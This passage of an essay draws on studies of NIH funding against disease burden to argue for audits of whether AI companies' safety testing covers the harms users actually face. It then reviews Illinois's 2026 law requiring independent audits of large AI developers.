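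Gillum and colleagues also tested whether funding followed public attention. They counted stories about each disease in ten large US newspapers and on national television news, and added up the income of charities devoted to it. Separately, newspaper stories explained 14% of the variation in funding, television stories 17% and charity income 24%. When the researchers combined the measures, only DALYs and charity income remained useful predictors, and together they explained 41%. Organised campaigners may matter more than headlines, or headlines may work partly by bringing in donations. A sample of 29 diseases is too small to separate these possibilities. The results do suggest that burden influenced NIH funding more than news coverage did, though both had less influence than one might expect.

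Later audits tested whether funding changed when burden did. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) covered 46 diseases. Burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. After accounting for past funding, the researchers found that burden added no statistically significant explanatory power. Some stability is reasonable because the burden of most diseases also changes slowly, but the correlation between changes in a disease's burden and changes in its funding was only 0.08. One explanation the researchers offer is that scientists and officials who have spent their careers on a disease argue for continuing to fund it. The same could happen at AI companies, since a team that has spent three years on one harm will have good ideas for continuing that work.

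Funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias did rise sharply, from $530 million in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, attribute this to a political decision, since the disease's share of the burden had hardly changed. They found that the increase weakened the relationship between funding and burden from 2016. Some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to grant applications that had little to do with it.

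An audit can also find a good match between funding and disease burden. Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013), in *New evidence on the allocation of NIH funds across diseases*, found a strong relationship between funding and both deaths and hospital stays across 107 diseases. They also found some evidence that money for clinical trials followed burden more closely than other funding did. They suggest that applied grants like these work as "safety valves" through which Congress and patient groups can press for particular priorities.

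Choices about method account for some of the disagreement. For 2019, Carter and Gevorkian found that DALYs explained about 5% of the variation, whereas Ballreich and colleagues found 29%. The two studies used different lists of diseases. Carter and Gevorkian also compared raw percentages, while Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme cases. Auditors of AI safety data would face the same choices, so they should make them before seeing the results.

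The NIH's traditional defence of how it allocates funding resembles the argument about marginal benefit. *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting* (Johnson, 1998) reports that the agency said it followed scientific opportunity, while critics said it often followed politics. A disease with a heavy burden may deserve little money if nobody has a promising idea for treating it. Ballreich and colleagues accept this principle but doubt that it explains the funding pattern, because the same diseases would have to have offered the best opportunities for at least 11 years. An AI company that uses marginal benefit to defend an uneven dataset should have to show its estimates of that benefit.

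### Correcting the gaps

Studies have reported gaps between NIH funding and disease burden for decades, but this evidently hasn't brought funding much closer to burden. A company that audits its coverage of AI harms therefore probably has to decide in advance what the findings will require it to do.

It could reserve part of its budget for harms that get little attention. The NIH reserved 10% of its research budget for AIDS every year, and IHME's *NIH to use burden of disease data* (2016) credits that decision with helping to change the course of the epidemic. AIDS did not lack publicity, but the example shows that a fixed share can protect work from competing demands for a long time. The protection can also last too long. In 2019 HIV/AIDS still received 7.7% of NIH funding, although it caused 0.4% of the US disease burden. That burden is presumably low partly because of the research, so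 the figures don't prove that the money was wasted. Still, a reserved budget should have an end date, after which someone has to argue for renewing it.

A company might reserve 15% of its red-teaming hours for the categories with the lowest coverage ratios and forbid managers to use those hours for whatever is in the news. The main risk is relabelling, as with the Alzheimer's grants. A team that needs 500 examples of bad health advice can move 500 prompts about illegal drugs into that category. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that audits of AI companies could become "a checkbox exercise", and recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of only validating the company's. A coverage auditor would therefore read a random sample of the entries and test the model on prompts the company hasn't seen, which the model will still fail if the company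 has merely relabelled its data.

Reserved hours help only with harms that somebody has listed. Gaikwad argues for evaluators who live and work in different circumstances from the developers, and doubts the current evaluation system will produce them without deliberate effort. Yu and colleagues suggest websites where outsiders can submit failures and get credit when a benchmark includes their submissions. A company could combine these ideas by paying people in several countries to use its model for ordinary tasks and report anything that goes wrong, without giving them a list of harms.

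The results of an open search give some indication of how many harms remain unknown. Suppose testers submit 200 reports, and 12 kinds of harm appear in only one report each. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next report will describe a new kind of harm is about 12 in 200, or 6%. If the figure is still 6% after another 200 reports, the search is worth continuing. The estimate applies only to harms that these testers could run into, so a low figure from London students would be very weak evidence about harms to farmers in Kenya.

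Gaps also change over time. *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases* repeated a 2015 comparison of NIH funding with the burden of skin diseases, using funding data from 2021 and 2022. Melanoma was still the most overfunded, and acne and dermatitis were still underfunded. But psoriasis, whose funding had matched its burden in 2015, had become the most underfunded. Someone relying on the first audit would have seen no reason to increase its funding. If a company audits its data only after a scandal, the scandal's subject will probably dominate the audit, so it makes sense to set audit dates in advance. AI products change much faster than skin diseases, and Brundage and colleagues recommend additional reviews after major releases and serious incidents. They also want audit conclusions to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

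Outside auditors would need access to usage data, which companies have some good reasons to keep secret. Conversations contain private information, and a detailed list of poorly tested harms would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Brundage and colleagues describe ways to reduce these risks, such as letting a few auditors read sensitive material on company premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise what is too sensitive to share. Auditors could then publish coverage ratios without publishing prompts, and wait longer to publish figures for dangerous subjects such as weapons. The study of Claude conversations shows that researchers can report how common a problem is without printing anyone's messages. But two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and researchers with no connection to the company can't repeat the analysis without its permission.

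### Audits required by law

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

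The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. However, these processes concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain acts by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these requirements. The auditor does not have to check whether the company's safety data match the harms its users experience, so a company with no data on health advice or emotional reliance could pass.

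The public may also learn little from the reports. Companies can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security, and according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted versions. The firm also says independent audits are under consideration in a draft federal bill.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers more kinds of harm than the Illinois law, including errors that harm users and social problems such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. But auditors under the proposal would mostly check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. If none of these mentions deskilling, an auditor could find the company fully compliant without noticing the gap. A coverage audit would catch the gap because its auditor starts from estimates of harm.

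Another Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would cover one group of everyday users, children. As introduced, it would require large chatbot providers and developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and it provides for audits of large developers. An auditor checking a child protection plan would at least have a reason to ask what data the company has about children.

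The existing Illinois law makes one small coverage audit easier. It requires developers to state which languages each new model supports. Anyone can compare that list with the languages in the model's published safety tests, without access to the company's internal records.
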